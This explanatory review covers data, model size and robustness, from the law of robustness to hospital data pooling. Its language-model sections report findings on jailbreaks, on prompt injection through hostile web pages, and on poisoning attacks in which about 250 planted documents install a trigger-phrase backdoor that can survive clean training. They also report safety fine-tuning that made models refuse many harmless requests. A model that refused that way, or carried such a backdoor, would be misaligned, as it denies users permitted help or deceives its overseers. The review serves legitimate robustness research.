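"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its prediction for MNIST with earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks of different sizes. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The paper describes its predicted range of 1 to 10 million parameters as far more accurate than the old rule of one parameter per example. This is true for the 95% level, but the old rule's prediction of 60,000 is proportionally about as close to the jump at 200,000 as the bottom of the paper's range is.

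For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust models might not exist yet because the networks of the time, with 100 million to a billion parameters, were too small by a couple of orders of magnitude. This estimate depends heavily on the number of images and their effective dimension. It uses the full collection of 14 million images, whereas robust ImageNet networks usually train on about 1.2 million. With the lower estimate of effective dimension, networks of that time were already large enough even for the full collection. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative and mention that images that vary over a small range can behave as if their dimension were higher.

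### What more data does to a model of fixed size

If p and d stay the same, the bound rises with the square root of n. Four times as many examples double the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, and keeping it unchanged takes four times as many parameters. More data therefore makes a smooth fit harder unless the model grows in proportion. This is consistent with the study of 36 vision models, in which robustness to visible alterations was more closely associated with model size than with data, although that study didn't measure Lipschitz constants.

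The CIFAR-10 results seem to show the opposite, because a thousandfold increase in images, nearly all of them generated, helped make a network of fixed size more robust. That increase should, under the formula, multiply the lowest possible Lipschitz constant by about 32. The network trained on each generated image only a few times, so it probably no longer fitted its training set closely enough for the bound to apply.

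Developers can also avoid the bound by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping helped in previous experiments with adversarial training.

Shrinking a large network after training is less promising. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor. Pruning removes parameters, and the choice of which ones to keep can store information about the data. *No Free Prune* (2024) proves a version of the law that adds this information to the parameter count, so a network pruned after training has a higher effective count than the number of parameters left in it.

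### How this fits with the 2018 theorem

The 2018 and 2021 theorems are compatible. The first concerns accuracy on new inputs under attack, for models of any size, while the second concerns how smoothly a model of limited size can fit its training examples. If a task needs ten times as many examples for robust accuracy, and the developer trains the model until it fits the noise in those examples, then a smooth fit also needs about ten times as many parameters.

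The 2021 theorem is consistent with the 2018 Gaussian model, in which more examples make a linear classifier more robust even though it always has d parameters. The 2021 formula with p = d would have L rise with √n, but the two classes in the Gaussian model barely overlap, so the labels contain almost no noise and the bound is close to zero.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that robustness on new inputs can require a far larger network than robustness on the training data. When the classes are well separated, a network with about nd parameters can correctly classify all n training examples under attack, where d is the input dimension. But for some distributions, low robust error on new inputs requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data vary in only k ways,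 the required size grows exponentially with k instead. These are worst cases, and real images may be much easier.

### Other kinds of data and network

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and proved a weaker bound, of order √(n/p), for any inputs of limited length. Under this bound, about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. For example, if all the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace and are still far apart, a model can store k coordinates per example instead of d, so the factor of d can mostly disappear. A smooth fit to data that satisfy isoperimetry in all d dimensions still requires about nd parameters.

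Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied an intermediate case, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve but still exponentially rare. The original bound still holds in this case, but only for models with at most about 16 parameters per training example. For larger models, the proof gives a weaker bound, which requires about n√d parameters for a smooth fit. For MNIST with all its pixels, that is about 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million.

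The 2021 theorem also assumes that parameters aren't enormous. Without a limit, a single parameter could encode a whole set of labels in its digits, and Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that exploits this. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it puts a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces can't cancel, so a smooth function can have only shallow ones, and one can rewrite it with moderate weights. With m neurons, the bound is about √(n/m), so a smooth fit takes roughly one neuron per training example. Each neuron has about d parameters, so the total is again about nd.

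Apart from the logarithmic factor, this bound matches the one conjectured for such networks in 2021. Wu and colleagues had said their own bound confirmed the conjecture for weights of moderate size, but they counted parameters, whereas the conjecture counts neurons, so their bound is weaker by a factor of √d.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extended the law from squared error to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use.

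### Can a training set be too large for any model?

Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that holds however many parameters a model has. If the model fits noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d). As more examples fill a limited space, some with different labels end up close together, and the function has to change steeply between them. Wu and colleagues call this the curse of big data, and suggest that developers whose dataset is very large for its dimension might remove examples or add input values.

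The effect is negligible at realistic sizes. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01. Even for 1.3 billion web images with an effective dimension of 40, it is only about 1.7. With the constants in the proof, n^(1/d) must exceed 768 before the bound forces L above 1, which takes more than 10⁴³ examples even in 15 dimensions. The result is a poor reason to discard training data. The same paper proves that, for some distributions, a smooth model needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict new inputs well, so too little data can be just as harmful.

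### Robustness on unseen data

Bubeck and Sellke say it is an open problem how their law relates to robustness on new inputs. They note that a model can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a model may be steep only in places that new images rarely come near, so its high Lipschitz constant would be weak evidence that those images are easy to attack.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to connect the two. They prove that a smooth model which fits noise must have a gap between its loss under attack on training data and on new data. For attacks of length up to ρ,

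gap ≥ σ² − (√(training error) + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. But 0.25 is the lowest error that any model can have on new data, with or without an attack. The gap is therefore guaranteed because the training loss is unrealistically low, and it doesn't show that the model is easy to attack on new inputs.

They then derive lower bounds on L. Across all smooth functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). Among functions with low loss under attack, it also depends on the size of the attack. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, and the paper has no experiments, so whether larger models are more robust on unseen data remains open.

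### When the law applies, and whether training finds a smooth fit

The strength of the bound depends on label noise, and with no noise a small smooth model might fit all the data. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If labels are +1 or −1 and 3.3% are wrong at random, σ² is about 0.13. Fitting all the labels smoothly then takes about 0.13 × nd parameters, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

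Even without noise, robust memorisation can require extra parameters, depending on the size of the attack. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied ReLU networks that must give the right answer everywhere within a set distance of each training example. When this distance is small enough, about √n parameters suffice for n examples, as in ordinary memorisation. But for a dataset the size of MNIST, their proof of this covers only distances below about one sixteen-millionth of the gap between the closest examples of different classes. Larger distances require more parameters, but the known upper and lower limits on the number are far apart.

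The law also applies only to models that closely fit their training set. Das and colleagues note that such a fit may be less common in current language models, which train on web-scale data of uneven quality.

Having enough parameters doesn't ensure that training finds a smooth solution. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli compared two simplified kinds of network in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023). The first keeps its first layer random and trains only the second. With common activation functions, it stays vulnerable at any size. The other, which approximates a network by the effect of small changes to its starting weights, becomes robust at about nd parameters if its neurons respond identically to an input and its negative. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory.

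Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that standard training can miss a robust solution even when one exists. Their result covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on about d examples, each of length √d and nearly at right angles to the others. Some network fits these examples and keeps its answer on each one unless the input moves a distance of order √d. But training leads to a network, whatever its width, whose answer on every example changes when one small pattern of constant length is added or subtracted. The proof requires fewer examples than dimensions, but in their experiments the same pattern also changed nearly all the answers on much larger training sets, and widening the network didn't help.

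## 2024 to 2026: language models and how much data their robustness takes

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Robustness means something different for these models than for image models, because text has no equivalent of a slight change to every pixel. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a question, while adding a line of nonsense to the end may leave the right answer unchanged.

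One kind of robustness is steadiness, or giving the same answer when a user rewords or misspells a question. Another is resistance to inputs designed to cause failure, such as text written to get past a spam filter or a jailbreak that gets an assistant to answer a request it should refuse. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds that a model should recognise questions that have no answer. Every model in that study did poorly on questions with an impossible premise and usually computed an answer anyway.

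Language models are still far from fully robust, and size alone doesn't explain the differences between them. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to prompts lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested. The relative loss ranged from about 7% for GPT-5-nano to 36% for the small Gemma-2-2B, but a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost less (10%) than one with 8 billion (12.6%). *LANTERN* (2026) also finds that larger models aren't always more robust, though they may handle typing errors slightly better. Neither study varied the amount of training data. The best evidence on data comes from experiments with attacks.

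### Model size, pretraining and attacked examples

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied two families of models. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers estimate that they were pretrained on at least 35 times as much text.

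Most of the tests were classification tasks with two possible answers. The models had to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful or more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary examples of a task. They then attacked it by adding a short, mostly meaningless string to each test input, and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong.

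Because the Pythia models share their pretraining data, differences between them mainly reflect size. The effect of size varied by task. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference.

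Size mattered less among the Qwen2.5 models. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the models' huge pretraining set, much of it text written by larger models. Another reason is the narrower range of sizes, and the two families also differ in design and later training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much robustness extra pretraining text provides.

Targeted examples had a much clearer effect. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the ordinary examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, which had produced only 1,000 attacked examples. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

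That is a small number next to the 20,000 ordinary examples. It doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover pretrained models, and these had already learned a great deal about language. The result also concerns only a few kinds of attack.

The larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. The 12-billion-parameter model trained for 5 rounds, which produced 1,000 attacked examples, and the 14-million-parameter model trained for 60, which produced 12,000. The researchers chose the number of rounds in advance to keep the amount of computation similar, so these figures don't show how much data each model needed. Models of all sizes improved at similar rates during training, and where larger models started with an advantage, they kept it but didn't widen it.

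Fewer examples didn't mean less computing, since each one costs more to create and process in a larger model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and estimated how the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grows with the number of parameters, N:

computing needed ∝ N^0.60

A model ten times larger would then need about 4 times as much computing for adversarial training (10^0.60). The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, so the multiple could be from 2.6 to 6. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times larger takes ten times the computing, so adversarial training becomes a smaller share of the total. The estimate is for simple classifiers, with a training recipe that changed with model size.

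Attackers can also use more computing. On the spam task, when the developer doubled the computing used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate at every model size by less than doubling the computing used for the attack. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computing than attack if the trend continues.

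The training examples also had to resemble the attack. All of them had the added string at the end of the text. When the researchers tested attacks with the string 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. A thousand examples therefore protected against a narrow class of attacks, and a developer who wants broader protection probably needs more varied examples as well as more of them.

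### Safety examples for assistants

Assistants that write free text are harder to assess because a developer has to judge whether a response is harmful. They can also seem safe by refusing too many requests.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how much adversarial fine-tuning can increase a model's refusals of harmless requests. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on adversarial examples cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But the model's refusals of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks rose from about 20% to between 74% and 84%. It also refused about a third of plain, harmless requests, up from 4.5%. A model with 3 billion parameters became even more resistant to jailbreaks and refused even more harmless requests. Adversarial training on images similarly reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

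Adding more examples of the same kind may not stop models from refusing harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on refusals, on explanations of why a request was a problem, or on both. The models trained only on explanations refused the fewest harmless requests, even when the number of safety examples was increased from 256 to 2,048.

The training method can matter more than a few hundred extra examples. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tested ways to keep a model safe while fine-tuning it to sort news articles. Adding 500 safe examples left the model far less safe than constraining how training could change certain tokens in its responses. The comparison included only one amount of added data, so it doesn't show how many examples would have worked as well as the constraint.

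Some developers use many more examples. *EASE* (2025), a safety method for small language models, uses 10,000 direct harmful requests and 10,000 adversarial ones, plus another 1,000 direct requests in its second stage. Larger models write some of the reasoning that the small models learn from. These studies don't establish a general minimum for training data, because they differ in the model, the attacks and the definition of a safe response.

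Synthetic examples can help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a program that searches for varied prompts a model handles badly. Fine-tuning on these prompts made a Llama 2 assistant more robust, including to some attacks unlike those in the training data, without reducing its general abilities. The researchers expect repeating the search and training to help further, much as Howe and colleagues found with classifiers.

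Variety in synthetic data isn't always an advantage, however. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared fine-tuning on text generated by one model with fine-tuning on text generated by several. When the fine-tuned models were small, text from a single small model was associated with a greater risk of harmful answers, but for a model with 70 billion parameters, the more diverse data increased the risk. The data was for general fine-tuning, not safety training, so the result is mainly a warning that fine-tuning for other purposes can weaken safety.

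### More computing at answer time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether writing more steps makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

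On tasks with clear rules, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models spent more computing on reasoning, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions.

More reasoning helped much less reliably when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could sometimes phrase a harmful request so that it wasn't clear whether answering would break the rules, and more reasoning didn't resolve the ambiguity. A developer would have to write clearer rules or supply examples that show which requests break them.

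Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning also makes several smaller open models more robust, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. If an attacker can see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust.

Attacks on images are harder to defend against. In OpenAI's tests of a version of o1 on attacked photographs, the maximum amount of reasoning lowered attack success only from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra computing helps only if training has already taught the model to interpret inputs like the attacked ones.

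They tested this on three versions of a model that takes both images and text: one with no adversarial training, one with a small amount, and one with adversarial training on web-scale data. The researchers told each version to ignore any writing in a picture, then measured how far it was from giving the attacker's chosen response, with higher scores being safer. The instruction raised the score of the most heavily trained version from 12.4 to 21.1, but raised the score of the lightly trained version only from 7.0 to 7.2. The attack succeeded against the version with no adversarial training.

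Extra computation at answer time can therefore replace some adversarial examples in text tasks with clear rules. For attacked images, it adds to the robustness that training data have already provided. It must also be repeated for every answer, while a developer produces the training examples only once.

### Unfiltered text and poisoned text

Much web text is of poor quality, so developers usually filter it before pretraining. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether filtering is worthwhile when computing power is plentiful and text is limited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens.

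Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. A model trained on a total of 10 billion tokens would repeat the most strictly filtered text about 700 times but the full sample only 15 times, so the filters' main disadvantage may be that they leave too little to learn from.

Large models also tolerated text the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Adding documents with shuffled words hurt the smallest model but improved a model with 330 million parameters after enough training, even with several times as much shuffled text as real text. A shuffled sentence still shows which words occur together. Adding strings of made-up words also did less harm to larger models.

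The amount of training needed before unfiltered text works better than filtered text grows quickly with the size of the dataset. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through a sample of 2 billion and ten through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would work better after around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of the computing used to pretrain the largest current models, so filtering still makes sense for most developers.

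This is good evidence that volume can help more than selection, but only for average prediction error on ordinary text. The researchers didn't test resistance to attacks. They also make an exception for text that is consistently wrong. A model trained on enough text that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will probably learn the error. In a small check on four subjects, they found that documents supporting the right answer to an exam question were at least ten times as common as documents contradicting it.

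Someone can create this exception by deliberately planting harmful text in the training data, which is known as poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their datasets grow. Many researchers had assumed that a poisoner would have to control a fixed percentage of the training set, which would make larger datasets safer. The team pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

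The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, also concludes that a bigger clean fine-tuning set doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

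These results are compatible with the filtering results. A few hundred documents among billions of tokens hardly affect a model's average error, so a model can predict ordinary text very well and still learn a harmful rule. Dilution probably fails because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so it rarely contradicts the rule.

Canale's experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters support this explanation. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 corrective examples were enough to remove a planted behaviour. General safety training by someone who didn't know the trigger used more data, all of it clean, but failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes.

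In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened its effect. They studied simple behaviours and left open whether these would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that the effects of poisoned pretraining text can survive clean later training and were stronger in larger models, over a range from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

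### Poisoned medical text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, the public text collection used to pretrain the Pythia models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, even without a trigger phrase. In a collection of 300 billion tokens, that share is about 3 million.

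The corrupted models matched clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who looked only at test scores would probably miss the problem. The researchers propose a screening method that could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study.

Alber and colleagues reported misinformation as a share of the training data, so their main result doesn't show whether a constant number of false documents would be enough. Dilution might work better against misinformation than against a secret phrase, because accurate medical text contradicts the false claims. It would probably protect common subjects best. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while specific drug names are among the rarest.

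### Altered medical questions

Language models score high on medical exams, but changing the questions can lower their scores sharply. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer to each of 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice.

All six models did worse. The only two reasoning models in the study lost the least, which suggests that reasoning helps. Of these, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.7% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.7%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 points.

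The researchers take the losses as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the new questions may also be harder, since a model has to rule out every other option instead of recognising one good answer. The size of each loss is uncertain because the test has only 68 questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19 points.

Later tests gave similar results. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that performance drops significantly when questions combine several statements, and substantially when no option is correct and the model should say so. One medical model, Med-Phi, improved on the Polish questions with no correct option but not on the English ones.

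Rewording a prompt seems to affect accuracy less than changing its content. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares two changes to health questions. Replacing professional terms with everyday language lowered the accuracy of open models by 1.8 points on average and left GPT-4.1-Nano's unchanged. Adding false information to the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for the open models and 8.0 for GPT-4.1-Nano. These small models had apparently learned enough medical vocabulary to handle lay terms, but they still tended to accept the information in the prompt as true.

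Larger models have some advantage. *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, a 2025 study of eight models on clinical multiple-choice questions, found that the smaller models in particular answered inconsistently. It also found that reasoning could make results worse, unlike in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), asking medical language models to think step by step lowered their accuracy by 5.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer. Asking a model to write out its steps is different from training it to reason, which may explain part of the disagreement.

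Most of these tests used small or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The studies show that medical language models can be fragile. But they compare finished models that differ in size, training method and data at once, so they don't show whether more medical text, or a few thousand well-chosen altered questions, would make the models more robust.

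## 2018 to 2024: when adding another hospital's data helped, and when it hurt

Few medical developers can collect a thousand times more data, as developers of image and language models have. Privacy rules keep most records inside the hospital that made them. Specialists usually have to label the data, and a disease that affects 1% of patients supplies only 100 cases in 10,000 scans. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) report in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* that only four major collections of intensive-care records were openly available, all from Europe or the United States.

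In medicine, robustness mostly means working well at a new hospital. A model can learn both the signs of disease and the practices of the hospital that supplied its data. For example, doctors at one hospital may order a particular set of tests whenever they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that learns to rely on those tests will do worse where doctors order different ones.

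One remedy is to train a separate model at each hospital, as three Dutch hospitals do to predict readmission to intensive care. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* notes that this is slow and costly, and may be difficult for hospitals with few records. The other remedy is to train one model on records from several hospitals.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks for radiology work on images from other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's rate was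 high partly because most of its images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling program also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

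| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model did about as well at each hospital as the model trained there alone. Most of the apparent gain behind the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

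The pooled model scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital model, so its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 there doesn't show that pooling made it less robust. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, so the pooled model's lead may be due to chance. It is clearer that a test set drawn from the training hospitals can make a pooled model look much better than it is.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some clues were obvious, such as the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

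Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department images from its ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards. Even data from one hospital can therefore contain this kind of shortcut.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 images, one per patient, and 10% of A's patients and 60% of B's have the disease. A model that recognises only the hospital could label everyone at A healthy and everyone at B diseased. It would be right about 900 patients at A and 600 at B, an accuracy of 75%, but it would miss all 100 diseased patients at A and wrongly label all 400 healthy patients at B as diseased. At a third hospital, its predictions would depend on whether the images happened to look more like A's or B's.

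A real model usually combines the shortcut with signs of disease. Training encourages this because knowing the hospital helps to predict the label in the pooled data. It no longer helps if the hospitals have equal disease rates. A developer could raise the share of A's images that show disease to about 60%, as at B, by keeping all 100 sick patients from A but only 67 of the healthy ones. This would mean discarding 833 images.

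Zech and colleagues directly tested the effect of unequal pneumonia rates at two hospitals. They built five groups of 20,000 patients each, with half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
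| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its data when the rates were equal. When they were unequal, it seemed to improve at those hospitals but did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, again because of the 39 cases. The 95% interval for the balanced group is 0.645 to 0.819, so the decline between rows is less certain than the widening gap between the last two columns.

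Performance didn't depend only on equal rates, however. The model trained on the original pool reached 0.815 in Indiana, even though the pool's rates were far more unequal than the balanced group's. The pool had roughly 16 times as many pneumonia cases, which may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

### Adding a second hospital in 108 settings

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, examined how often the harm is greater than the benefit. They used four public chest X-ray collections, MIMIC, CheXpert, PadChest and the NIH collection, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. The nine labels were seven findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, plus "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's data and another on that data plus a second hospital's, then tested both on both hospitals. Four starting hospitals,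 three additions for each and nine labels make 108 settings.

They divided the patients into four groups, those with and without the finding at each hospital, and scored each model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The hospital-only model in the example above is 75% accurate overall, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. This is surprising, because half of the test concerned that hospital. When the researchers cut the pooled training set to the size of the original one, accuracy fell in 51% of settings. The extra images therefore helped, but often not enough to prevent a drop in accuracy.

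The pattern of errors suggests that the models used the hospital shortcut. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for patients whom a hospital-only rule would classify correctly and fell for the others. The X-rays also contained plenty of information about the hospital. From an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the X-ray, a network could identify the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

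Adding another hospital's data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely more on which hospital the data came from when the disease is hard to see. For most findings, the results were also worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original. This may be partly because a model trained on a smaller share of sick patients tends to call fewer patients sick, which lowers accuracy on the sick groups even if the model ignores the hospital.

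Balancing the hospitals' disease rates reduced the harm from adding a hospital but didn't eliminate it. The researchers removed healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. In the 47 settings where adding a hospital had hurt, the balanced pool did better than the unbalanced one in 45, but it also beat a single hospital in only 33. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the other 61 settings, probably because it threw away data. Across all 108 settings, the balanced pool was worse than a single hospital in about 19%, compared with 43% for the unbalanced pool.

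Balancing helped most when the disease rates differed most. It was also more reliable when the researchers kept the training sets the same size, doing harm in 16% of settings compared with about a quarter otherwise. Developers should therefore expect better results if they can equalise the rates by collecting more sick patients instead of discarding healthy ones.

### Choosing which hospital to add

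Hospitals differ in more than their disease rates. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) considered a hospital that has used all its own records and must decide which other hospitals' records to add. More examples usually improve a model, but records from elsewhere make the training set less representative of the patients the model will serve.

Let δ measure how much a set of records differs from those of the hospital where the model will be used. If a developer has n₁ records with mismatch δ₁ and adds n₂ records with mismatch δ₂, the mismatch of the pool is at most the weighted average

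(n₁ × δ₁ + n₂ × δ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

For example, 1,500 local records with no mismatch and 4,500 outside records with a mismatch of 0.2 give a pool with a mismatch of at most 0.15. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source increases the pool's mismatch if the source's own mismatch is larger than the pool's by a sufficient margin. An earlier theorem then links mismatch to error:

error at the hospital ≤ error on the training data + mismatch + a constant

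The constant is small if some single model could do well on both sets of patients. The theorem gives only an upper limit on error, so greater mismatch could make a model worse but doesn't have to. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether adding data hurts.

Shen and colleagues took 1,500 intensive-care stays from each of 12 American hospitals and trained models to predict which patients would die. Adding a second hospital's records had mixed effects. Records from one hospital raised the AUC at another by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01. Comparing the hospitals' patients by age, sex, race and death rate did not reliably predict how well a model would transfer between them. A different comparison worked somewhat better:

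1. Take a sample of records from the local hospital and from each candidate.
2. For each candidate, train a simple classifier to tell its records from the local ones.
3. Average the probability that the classifier gives to the candidate's records of being the candidate's. About 0.5 means the hospitals are alike, and close to 1 means they are very different.
4. Add the candidates with the lowest averages first.

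Samples of 100 records gave almost the same scores as samples of 2,000, so a hospital could make this check before negotiating for a full dataset.

At one hospital, a model trained on local records alone had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left the AUC at 0.842. Each addition quadrupled the training set, so the differences came from which records were added.

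The rule is a weak guide, because the correlation between the similarity score and the change in AUC at a new hospital was only −0.30. For one type of neural network, data from even the three least similar hospitals helped slightly. A better average also did not always mean better results for every group of patients. At the hospital where the AUC rose to 0.855, accuracy for the worst-served racial group fell from 75% to 50%, although that group was probably very small.

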